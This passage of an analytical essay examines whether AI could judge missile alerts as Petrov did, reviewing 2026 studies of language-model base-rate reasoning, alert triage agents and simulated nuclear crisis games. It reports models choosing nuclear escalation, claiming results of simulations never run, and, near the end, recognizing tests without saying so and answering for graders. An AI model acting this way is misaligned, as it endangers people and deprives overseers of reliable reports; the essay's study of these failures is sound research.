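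Petrov had spent weeks debugging Oko's main computer, so he could judge its "highest" reliability rating knowing how the system produced it. The cadet study gives some support to the idea that such knowledge matters. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the comparison group changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases. General familiarity with AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Knowing how well a particular system has performed may therefore be more useful than knowing about AI in general.

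An operator of a newer system might find it harder to gain the knowledge Petrov had. Burga points out that a real AI might analyze thousands of indicators, far more than a person could check in a few minutes. Horowitz and colleagues add that people who rely on automation can lose the skills they need to take over from it. An officer who can't follow the program's analysis could still reason from the number of missiles detected, provided the screen shows it.

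More accurate warning systems may also make their users less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. The rare-target effect may be one reason, since people tend to miss rare targets, and the mistakes of a system that is almost always right are rare. Petrov already distrusted Oko, but he might have doubted the same alert much less if the system had worked well for ten years.

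### Training and other remedies

In Burga's experiment, one earlier false alarm brought the launch rate back almost to what it was without AI. Burga concludes that the failure led people to rely on their own reasoning again, and he recommends showing operators simulated failures. A simpler explanation could also fit the result, that participants stopped paying attention to the AI. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations because it did not include a crisis in which the AI's warning was correct and the indicators were ambiguous. The training and the test also used the same kind of failure, so it is unclear whether practice with one fault would prepare an officer for a different one.

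The most promising remedy for missed targets is to mix known targets into the work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, students found more of the other Ts, and false alarms stayed rare. Airports already insert fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners.

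Other studies are less favorable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that seven earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues found only one method that helped, bursts of frequent targets with feedback. That method also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Becker and colleagues also list several methods that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at.

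Missile warning would add other problems. In Becker and colleagues' later experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the inserted targets matched the real ones, and nobody knows what a real attack would look like. The method also seems to work by making targets feel more common, which is the opposite of what base-rate skepticism requires. Putting simulated attacks on live screens would also risk repeating the false alarm of November 1979, which began with a training tape. Simulating machine errors during exercises would be safer and would give officers practice at finding the program's mistakes.

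Another remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Kahn and colleagues cite a review favoring designs that make people check the machine's output independently. Participants in their own experiment and in the dengue study answered before seeing the advice, but neither study included a group that saw the advice immediately, so they do not show how much this helps. The remedy may also have a limit, because people's first answers in the dengue study gradually moved toward the biased AI's. An officer who had worked with a program for years might record a separate judgment every time and still base it on expectations learned from the program.

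## Whether language models use base rates when they judge alerts

Sensor classifiers learn only from the examples that engineers give them. A large language model is trained to continue text, including books, news and technical reports, and then adjusted to follow instructions. Its training text probably includes accounts of nuclear doctrine, sensor faults and Petrov, so it may have an attack model that sensor classifiers lack.

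A model would need three abilities to use that knowledge as Petrov did. It would have to calculate the probability of an attack correctly when given the base rate, recall a suitable base rate when not given one, and apply it even when a high-confidence alert indicates an attack. Asking a model about the five missiles of 1983 would test these abilities poorly, because it could repeat the famous answer. Researchers have tested models on less familiar problems, including ones about invented proteins and computer-security alerts.

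### Calculating with a stated base rate

Recent models do Bayesian arithmetic well if they can reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of fictional protein and six possible experiments. They gave each model the prior, the probability of every experimental result and the results so far, and compared its answers with those from Bayes' rule. Models that had to answer immediately did poorly. The newer ones often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. When three of the newer models could reason first, their answers were almost exact.

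A harder version had no exact formula and required a simulation. Models that could not run code identified the need for a simulation but sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the correct probabilities once it could use Python. A warning agent would therefore need to be able to run code, and someone would need to check that it had done so.

Consistency also depends on whether the questions are asked in the same conversation. Filbry and colleagues asked for probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 95% on a review site. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers contradicted each other more than half the time for almost every model and type of contradiction. Contradictions were much rarer within a single conversation. An agent that opened a new conversation for each question could give a higher probability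 to an attack with at least ten missiles than to one with at least five.

In preliminary screening for *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), scores on base-rate problems were already near the maximum. The paper tested models from late 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one set of problems, a test detects 90% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. The correct probability after a positive result is 8.3% if the base rate is 1%, 50% if it is 10%, and 79.4% if it is 30%.

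In follow-up experiments, the error still depended on the form of the question. A short worked calculation brought it close to the minimum, but asking for a weight beside each of several estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. That increase would be small if the true probability were 50%, but it is about three times the 0.9% probability of an attack in the earlier calm example. Jhang also warns that misleading context can still affect a model whose arithmetic is nearly perfect.

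The lowest base rate in these problems, 1%, is a thousand times higher than 1 in 100,000. The same formula applies at lower base rates, so a model that can reason and use a calculator should be able to solve those problems too.

Models use a base rate less accurately when it is only one part of a quick judgment. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six small open models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and told them what share of the texts were AI-written. Raising that share from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of answering "AI" by 16. In the versions trained only to predict text, the odds rose by a factor of 1.2 to 4. Five of the six versions further trained as assistants overreacted, multiplying the odds by about 39 to 56,000.

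Errors of this kind would be much larger for rare events. Changing the base rate from even odds to 1 in 100,000 should divide the odds of an attack by about 100,000. A model that shifted its log odds by half the correct amount would divide the odds by only about 300, and would rate far too many alerts as real. A model that shifted its log odds by twice the correct amount would divide the odds by 10 billion, and would rate almost any alert as false. Laubrock cautions that the assistant versions gave more extreme answers in general, and that the size of the overreaction depended on the wording. The models also had to answer without reasoning first.

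### Recalling a base rate when nobody supplies one

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, had models supply their own base rates. They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now several generations old, in five experiments with more than 5,000 trials. The first main study, with 420 conversations per model, described a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, learned that one of the two had performed surgery, and estimated the chance again. It also estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, either before or after the other questions.

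Both models' estimates reflected the fact that doctors are more often men. Before the clue, the median chance that the man was the doctor was 73% for GPT-4o and about 67% for Claude. After it, their answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives for their own numbers. But in 99% to 100% of trials, the models estimated that nurses never perform surgery. If so, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, and the base rate no longer matters. All 210 of Claude's final answers were 100% when it had to give these frequencies first, compared with a median of 95% when it gave them last.

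The same habit could prevent base-rate skepticism in missile warning. If a model assumed that a warning system reports an attack with the "highest" reliability only when the attack is real, it would be certain of an attack after any such report, however low the prior. A model can doubt the alert, as Petrov did, only if it gives false alarms a probability above zero.

In their second main study, Vitali and Banaji tested whether the models would accept base-rate reasoning from someone else. The models first judged who was a pilot and who was a flight attendant. They then rated a person who had said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had also performed surgery. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4o's median rating was 2 for accuracy, intelligence, fairness and justness, and Claude's was 1. People's median ratings in an earlier study were 3 to 4.

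Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy because the models had just used base rates themselves. Their first study suggests that the low accuracy ratings may instead follow from the models' own beliefs about nurses. If nurses never perform surgery, both people are certainly doctors, so the person's statement is wrong.

*MoBayes* (2026) reports how well a newer model, GPT-5.4, diagnosed 49 diseases grouped by how common they are. Working alone, GPT-5.4 did much worse on rare diseases, even though it declined to answer more often for them. A system in which a smaller model passed information to a separate Bayesian program did about equally well on common and rare diseases. The program's tables of symptoms ignored how common each disease was, which helps explain its even results. Poor accuracy on rare diseases is weak evidence that a model neglects base rates, because a doctor who uses base rates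 correctly will also miss rare diseases more often. The same symptoms usually have a more common cause.

Neither study compared a model's recalled base rate with a known figure for a very rare event. Researchers could do this for missile warning by asking models how often warning systems gave serious false alarms and checking the answers against the American records from 1977 to 1983.

### The default answer in computer logs

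A language model can lean toward raising or dismissing alarms even when the prompt contains no information about base rates. Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, tested this on logs from a supercomputer, a file system, a computing cluster and a cloud service. They took 150 five-line excerpts from each source, half of them anomalous, and asked language models which excerpts showed a problem.

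Given only the instructions, Mistral-Small flagged 99.3% of the supercomputer excerpts, 98.7% of the file-system excerpts and all of the cloud excerpts. Its accuracy was between 50.0% and 50.7%, about the level of chance. When the prompt also included two fixed examples, both Mistral-Small and a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, flagged too few of the file-system and cloud excerpts, in one case only 1.6%.

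The prompt did not include the proportion of anomalous excerpts, which was half, so a model that flagged many or few excerpts could still have been using base rates. But a stable estimate of how often computers fail could not explain why a model flags nearly every excerpt with one prompt and very few with another.

Claude Haiku 4.5, tested once without examples, flagged 92% of the supercomputer excerpts and 86% of the cluster excerpts, but only 18% of the cloud excerpts and 11% of the file-system excerpts. Llama-3.1-70B erred in the same direction as Haiku on each source, possibly because some logs contain more words that sound alarming.

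Patel and colleagues got better results by adding the three most similar past excerpts to each prompt, with their correct labels. In seven of eight combinations of model and log source, the model then flagged between 15% and 85% of excerpts. Detection was best on the supercomputer and cluster logs. A missile-warning agent could look up past alerts this way, but it would find only false alarms, which would make it more likely to dismiss the next alert too.

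### Agents that investigate security alerts

Language-model agents can also search for evidence before they answer, which is closer to what Petrov's crew did when they checked the equipment. Computer security is a good place to test this because researchers can stage the attacks themselves, so they know which alerts are real.

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 cases based on real incidents. About 60% were attacks and 40% were harmless activity that had set off an alert. The agent recognized 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alerts. The company's operational data suggest that human analysts typically recognize 85% to 90% of attacks and dismiss 70% to 80% of false alerts. The agent did worst on alerts about malicious files, dismissing fewer than half of the false ones.

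Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, found that GPT-4.1 had the opposite problem and missed many alerts caused by a attack. They replayed four days of network records containing a multi-stage attack and had the model investigate 1,247 of the resulting alerts. The attack had caused 225 of them, or 18%. They tried five common ways of organizing the work, such as answering after a few searches, taking a majority vote of three investigations, and having the model review its own answer. The best method missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

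Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. With one method, the agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. Across all five methods, the agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of these (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of all alerts, so an empty search was no evidence that an alert was harmless.

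A blank radar screen could mislead a warning officer in the same way if it was too early for radar to detect a warhead, as may have been the case when Petrov called his command. An agent would need to know when each sensor could first detect a missile before treating a lack of detections as evidence against an attack.

Asking GPT-4.1 to check its own work made the results worse. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, while another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several agents. One gathers evidence and proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third makes the final decision or asks for more evidence. The third agent can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the investigation has been thorough enough.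 This method missed 3.1% of attack alerts.

The test was easier than that result suggests. Two kinds of web-server alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A rule that flagged only those two kinds would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Nobody would have known that rule in advance, but the result still shows only that the method worked on one attack with a clear signature.

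### The same systems when real cases are rare

Real cases were far more common in these tests than attacks are in missile warning. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) shows how the frequency of errors affects the share of alarms that are real. It tested 12 models, including several from late 2026, on checking medical-physics calculations, half of which contained a planted error. The five best models detected at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on at most 4% of the correct calculations. When the other seven models saw only a colleague's final result, at most 9% of their alarms would be real if 1% of calculations were wrong.

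The table extends that calculation to the security and log tests. It assumes that each system's detection and false-alarm rates would stay the same if real cases became rarer. Some of the false-alarm rates come from the published scores.

| Test | Real cases in the test | Real cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Chance a flag is real if 1 case in 100 is real | Chance a flag is real if 1 case in 10,000 is real |
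|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues: Mistral-Small, cloud logs, no examples | 50% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Begimher and colleagues: security agent | 60% | 97.1% | 26.6% | 3.5% | 0.04% |
| Nusrat: five best models | 50% | At least 96.7% | At most 4% | At least 20% | At least 0.2% |
| Tsegai and colleagues: several agents | 18% | 96.9% | 1.2% | 45% | 0.8% |
| Tsegai and colleagues: best single-agent method | 18% | 59.6% | 0.1% | 86% | 6% |

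The 1-in-100 column is close to the calm example, in which about 0.9% of serious alerts were real. Small alerts, which have about a 1 in 5,300 chance of being real, are nearer to the last column. An attack on 1 night in 100,000 is rarer still, so a program that judged every night instead of every serious alert would need an even lower false-alarm rate.

The multi-agent method missed fewer attacks, but its alarms are less credible when attacks are rare. It flagged about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, while the best single-agent method flagged about one. In a million alerts that included 100 real attacks, the multi-agent method would catch about 97 of them and raise nearly 12,000 false alarms, while the single-agent method would catch about 60 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The single-agent method's false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it is based on one case. Which method is better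 depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Real failures were much rarer in a study of automated evaluators, language models that check another AI system's answers. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 evaluators at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Each evaluator looked for one type of failure, such as a factual error or a truncated answer. Over six months, the evaluators made 2.5 million checks and reported 140,000 failures, but a second model did not confirm 94% of those reports.

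The researchers revised the instructions so that only clear and serious failures counted, chose the best model for each evaluator, and often required several runs to agree before raising a flag. On 2,482 artificial test cases, the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% (24 of 4,002) to 48.9% (43 of 88). The 43 correct flags came from about 52,000 checks, since 21 evaluators checked every case, so at least about 1 in 1,200 checks involved a real failure.

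These changes raised the threshold for a flag, much as the earlier base-rate correction did for a classifier. People made these changes after seeing thousands of false alarms, so the result does not show that the models recognized how rare failures were. The 21 evaluators also caught all 570 artificial examples of severe failures they were tested on. Some evaluators had only 12 examples, however, so their perfect scores are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

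The security and evaluator tests measure how cautious a system is, but not whether it would become more cautious if attacks became rarer. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same alert with stated base rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The agent's odds of an attack should fall by a factor of about 100 at each step. The stress test suggested earlier, which varies only the missile count, would show whether the agent also uses an attack model.

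### Sources that state their own reliability

Petrov distrusted Oko's "highest" reliability rating because he knew how the system produced it. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to consider how reliable a source is before accepting its claim. The model first received clues that supported one answer with probability *p*. A source then asserted the opposite and stated that it was right with probability *r*. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the source's answer become

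((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*r* / (1 − *r*))

These odds are above 1 only when *r* is greater than *p*. A source that is right 75% of the time should therefore change an answer held with 70% confidence, but not one held with 80% confidence.

Training the model to be more or less willing to change its answer did not teach it this rule. As its acceptance of reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, its rejection of sources no better than a coin flip fell from 85% to 0%. Yang and Yeung then used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers, on examples covering many combinations of *p* and *r*. Over three training runs, the share of correct decisions averaged 84%, up from 64% before training. Explaining the rule in the prompt without training raised the share to only 72%.

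The trained model judged a source's reliability by the source's own claim. When an independent audit contradicted that claim, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% before training. A program trained this way might therefore have accepted Oko's "highest" rating over Petrov's knowledge of the system's faults. Yang and Yeung suggest adding training examples in which audits and claims conflict.

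The experiment also used initial confidence levels of only 60% to 90%. If a model is 99.999% confident that no attack is under way, a single report should change its answer only if the source is wrong less than once in 100,000 times. No warning system has a long enough record to show that its error rate is that low.

### Trends that suddenly reverse

A model can also recall a relevant fact and then fail to use it. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found this in forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster before suddenly falling. They gave 27 models data from the rising phase of 50 simulated epidemics and had them forecast a range of possible case numbers. More capable models did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. In a control test with steady growth and similar drops, more capable models did better (+0.61).

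The problem was mainly in the upper tail of the forecasts. The more capable models detected the accelerating growth and extended it in their high estimates, while their low estimates changed little. When growth stopped, the high estimates were far too high. The pattern also appeared in real data for COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation, but not for influenza, which grew less explosively.

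Missing knowledge does not fully explain the errors. When asked directly about the hyperinflation data, models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 tests. In one forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilize prices but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. Identifying the data helped in some cases, and for COVID-19 it made the more capable models better again.

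Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models made worse full forecasts in a strategy game. A common scoring method hid this, because the same models scored better when asked only whether a value would pass a chosen threshold. A warning agent could similarly do well on yes-or-no questions about whether a crisis will worsen while greatly overestimating how far it will go.

The five sirens of 1983 came one at a time, more like steady growth than an epidemic, so this result does not imply that a more capable model would have misread them. The greater risk is that it would misjudge the prior. In a crisis where exercises, troop movements and threats are increasing rapidly, it might extend the trend toward war and neglect how many crises have ended peacefully.

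### What prompts can and cannot fix

Prompts and procedures explain many of the failures in sorting alerts. In the log tests, a few lines of added text changed whether a model flagged almost everything or almost nothing. In the security test, the five original methods between them caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, but no single method caught more than about 134. The evidence was often available, but the agent did not look for it or misread a search that returned nothing. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, did almost as well as GPT-4.1 when it used the multi-agent method.

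General warnings about bias help much less than changes to the procedure. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on problems covering four biases, including base-rate neglect. Instructions meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy by 4.4%, though this figure combines all four biases. Merrill and colleagues likewise found that telling models a trend "may or may not continue" did not fix their forecasts of COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

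Correcting a model's general preference for one answer did not work well either. In the study by Patel and colleagues, 11 of 24 combinations of model, log source and prompt flagged fewer than 15% or more than 85% of excerpts before correction. That number was 10 after one standard correction and 12 after another.

Other failures come from the models themselves. Laubrock used identical prompts for the original and assistant versions, so the assistant training caused the change from underreacting to overreacting. Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama-3.1, each with and without assistant training, and found that greater size and assistant training each made the epidemic forecasts worse.

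Late-2026 models can also fail to apply a rule that they use correctly elsewhere. In one of Nusrat's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 included a necessary correction for distance in all 20 of its own calculations, but accepted 6 of 20 results from a colleague who had left it out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 omitted the correction from 19 of its own 20 calculations, and from 14 of 20 when it used more reasoning. Similarly, a model that explains base rates correctly when asked could fail to apply them to an alert that comes with a confident conclusion.

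A prompt's effect also depends on the model. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator lowered the share of answers that passed from 97% to 11% in one day, although the team found no real drop in quality. A similar upgrade could make a warning agent start flagging nearly everything, even if its prompt stayed the same.

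## Language models in simulated nuclear crises and in alerts they take for tests

The alert tests in the last section had known answers, but none involved missiles. Researchers have also placed language models in imaginary nuclear crises, which are closer in subject to Petrov's case but usually have no right answer. These simulations measure how readily a model threatens or uses nuclear weapons, rather than the skill Petrov needed, which was judging whether a warning was true.

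### Crisis games between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war, and no model ever chose any of the eight that were concessions.

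At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefield use, in 20 of 21 games (95%). The exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which never went beyond nuclear signaling, such as putting forces on alert. Both sides also engaged in nuclear signaling in 95% of games, the figure in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026).

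A side reached full-scale nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, but the game escalated it by accident. Under the game's rules, there was a small probability that a model's action would be replaced with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told. Such accidents happened in 86% of games. Payne's counts for each model include the accidental actions, so some of the tactical strikes may have been accidents too.

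GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. But missile warning always involves a deadline, and a model that looks restrained when it has plenty of time may not be when it has ten minutes.

### One model, very different rates

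Models escalated much less in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. Eight models each advised a real country in 76 escalation scenarios, choosing among five options from no escalation to nuclear use. They chose nuclear use in less than 2% of responses, but a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

The models also answered inconsistently. The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of those prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A warning agent might answer a real alert only once, so its advice could depend partly on chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses.

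Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision, the last move of a board game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game at once with no possibility of retaliation. GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| Setting | What GPT-5.2 did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: advice on a written scenario | Recommended nuclear use | Under 0.01% of responses |
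| Payne: games without a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons or worse | 17% of games |
| Payne: games with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons or worse | 100% of games |
| Touchent: a winning last move | Launched | 93% to 100% of runs |

The figures use different units, since a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers one. But they vary too widely for any of them to be a fixed property of the model. Much of the variation comes from the rules. Touchent's prompt made launching the best move and did not mention civilians. It presented the decision as a game partly because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use.

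Seemingly irrelevant details changed the results too. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, models chose nuclear options 10% of the time when advising the United States and 31% when advising North Korea, though real differences in doctrine may explain some of that gap.

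War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that such games provide data about language models, not about how people behave in crises. The games are also poor evidence of how a model would judge an alert.

### What the simulations leave out

In all three studies, the model could trust the description of what had happened, whereas Petrov had to decide whether the missiles his system reported were real. Payne's models saw the opponent's actual move. In an example that Jensen and colleagues publish in full, China has already destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons, and the model has to recommend a response. Never doubting a report would not hurt a model's performance in these settings.

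The benchmark's designers set no correct answers, so it could not measure this skill even if some of its scenarios involved doubtful warnings. It also does not offer the option to ask for more information, which is often the best response to an alert.

Payne's simulated accidents are the closest these studies come to a false alarm, because the opponent had to guess whether an attack was deliberate, but the attack had still taken place. Nuclear use was also so common in these games that a model with an accurate base rate should have given it a high probability.

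A low rate of nuclear use is little evidence that a model is skeptical of alerts or can recognize a false one. A model might rate an alert as certainly real and still advise waiting, as the Soviet procedure required. It might also rate an attack as unlikely and still recommend a strike because it weights missing a real attack far more heavily than a false alarm.

One of Payne's games shows a model relying too heavily on past frequencies. For 18 turns, GPT-5.2 had mostly done less than it signaled. On the last turn before the deadline, Gemini cited that pattern and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear one. The pattern came from turns when GPT-5.2 lost little by waiting, and it stopped holding when waiting meant certain defeat. A warning agent could make the same mistake by applying a base rate from quiet years to a crisis.

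The experiment by Tao Burga, described earlier, came closer to Petrov's problem because its mild indicators conflicted with a confident AI warning. It also measured beliefs separately from decisions. Given the same indicators, the two language models rated three of the five crises as riskier than people did. GPT-3.5 also tended to launch once it put the chance of an attack above about 54%, compared with 61% for people. Either difference might make a model launch more often, but they would need different remedies.

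However, Burga's models are old, and the experiment did not vary the number of missiles or include a surprising warning that turned out to be correct. No published study appears to have tested a current language model on a doubtful missile alert with a known answer.

### Why the 1983 story is a poor test

The simplest test would be to describe the night of 26 September 1983 to a model and ask what it would do, but a correct answer would prove little. The story and its solution are common in the public text on which models train, so a model could repeat Petrov's answer and his reasons from familiar passages. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) gives the alert, the five missiles, the reason for doubt and the true cause in a few sentences, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) calls the episode an "oft-cited example".

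Researchers could change facts that affect the answer, since a model could still recognize five missiles and a new satellite system if only the names were changed. The table uses the assumptions of the earlier worked example, in which 1% of attacks and half of false alarms show five or fewer missiles. The last row also assumes that 90% of small attacks and 10% of small false alarms appear aimed at command centers.

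| Alert | Answer from the familiar story | Probability of attack on the stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Five missiles, calm | False alarm | 0.02% |
| 300 missiles, calm | False alarm | About 2% |
| Five missiles, crisis | False alarm | About 2% |
| 300 missiles, crisis | False alarm | 65% |
| Five missiles aimed at command centers, crisis | False alarm | 15% |

A yes-or-no question about whether the alert is real would miss most of these differences. In calm times "false alarm" is the more likely answer for both five and 300 missiles, so a model that only repeats the story's verdict would be right both times. It would be wrong only in the crisis version with 300 missiles. Asking for the probability that the alert is real would show whether the model had used the missile count, because that probability should rise about a hundredfold between the first two rows.

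The version with command centers tests whether a model relies on the number five alone, even when the targets suggest a small strike on the leadership.

Another kind of question would keep Petrov's logic but change the familiar details. Suppose a gas leak in a long tunnel would normally set off hundreds of detectors within a minute, but only five have gone off, all installed last month. As in Petrov's case, there are too few signals for a real event, but there is no famous answer to repeat. A model that solves the missile problem but not the tunnel problem has probably remembered the answer to the first. Researchers could also look for details borrowed from Petrov's story, such as an answer that attributes the alert to sunlight reflecting off clouds when the question mentioned neither.

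### A direct test

A fuller test would independently vary the number of missiles, the sensor's history and the level of tension. Three settings for each would give 27 kinds of alert. A program would first set whether the attack was real and then generate the evidence from stated probabilities, so the researchers would know both the truth and the probability of a real attack under Bayes' rule.

The test would mainly measure how far the language model's odds of an attack move when one thing changes, as in the tests of base rates and missile counts suggested earlier. For example, if the sensor's false alarms go from 1 night in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the odds should fall to about a tenth of what they were. A second set of questions would describe the sensor and the crisis in words, without numbers, to show what base rate and attack model the language model assumes on its own.

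The model should give a probability and recommend an action separately, with the option to ask for more evidence. Researchers would need to run each question several times, because the benchmark answers were unstable, and some versions should impose a short deadline. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of simulated attacks, they would need to test it on about 300 attacks without a miss, by the rule of three.

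A study of weather warnings illustrates why the test also needs cases without an alert. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) gave a model real data from the US National Weather Service, including 32 cases in which no alert was in force. With a neutral prompt, the model reported some level of danger in 28 of them. Adding one sentence about how to treat an absence of alerts reduced this to 10. Most of the false alarms were mild, and a stricter definition of a false alarm brought the rate much closer to zero. Researchers should therefore choose the definition before running the test.

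The same study shows that small samples and automatic scoring can mislead. One version of the system never gave false reassurance in a 16-case pilot, but it did in the larger test. An automatic text search later found a significant difference between two versions, but the difference disappeared when people labeled the answers by hand.

People have already taken a simple version of such a test in a game described in *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective*. Players in Petrov's role received a missile report every hour and had ten minutes to decide what to tell the generals, who could launch. One report showed an absurdly large number of missiles, and the players doubted it after reading the public messages between the two sides. An AI version could include similar messages, some reassuring and some threatening, to test whether a model uses evidence from outside the sensors.

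Researchers would have to keep the questions private. Once they published the alerts and answers, later models could learn those as well.

### Mistaking a real alert for a test

A model that recognized such a test would have good reason to ignore the stated base rate. Attacks usually make up a far larger share of test cases than of real-world alerts, and they were about 60% of the cases in the security benchmark in the last section. If a prompt put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100,000 but the model estimated that half the test cases were attacks, it would be right to give a higher figure, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it neglected base rates.

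In actual use, a model's suspicion that an alert is a test could have the opposite effect. Nearly every nuclear alert that a language model has encountered was fiction, history, an exercise or a test, so it might dismiss a real alert as another test. This would look like base-rate skepticism because it relies on the rarity of real alerts, but it would differ from Petrov's doubt about the sensor because the model would doubt that the whole situation was real.

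A model that suspects a test would respond to evidence differently from someone who doubts the sensor. A report of more missiles should make the person more worried, but it might make the model more confident that it is in a test, because the situation would look more like a film. Confirmation from a radar should remove most doubts about a satellite, but a tester could invent the radar data too. Telling the model that the alert is not a drill would hardly help, since fictional alerts often include the same words.

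Suspicion that an alert is a test can also lead to the opposite error. Reporting an attack in a test harms nobody, so a model may give whatever answer it expects a grader to reward. It could even recommend a launch that it would reject if it took the missiles to be real. This may have affected Payne's and Touchent's results, since both studies used artificial scenarios and Touchent's prompt explicitly described a game.

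A deployed warning agent would have some evidence that its situation was real, such as months of routine sensor data that would be tedious to fake. But drills could weaken that evidence. If officers inserted one realistic simulated attack a week into the live data and real attacks occurred on 1 night in 100,000, there would be about 14,000 drills for every real attack. An agent that could not tell them apart would be right to assume that any apparent attack was a drill.

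### How often models recognize tests

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Needham and colleagues (2025) found models can often tell when they are being tested, and that other research found this ability grows with model size. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built a tool that compares transcripts of tests with transcripts of ordinary use to measure how reliably a model recognizes tests and how easy a particular test is to recognize. Researchers could use it to check whether models recognize a set of missile alerts as a test before relying on the results.

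Models recognize tests when asked much more often than they mention such suspicions unprompted. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) searched models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested and found them extremely rare. It treats the rate of such remarks as a lower limit, because a model may recognize a test without writing so. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos 5 that the model recognized tests at significant rates and did not always say so. Reading a warning agent's reasoning would therefore not reliably show whether it had taken an alert for a test.

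Extreme scenarios, such as a nuclear attack, may be especially likely to make a model suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more remarks about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model worded them. The clear cases appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios.

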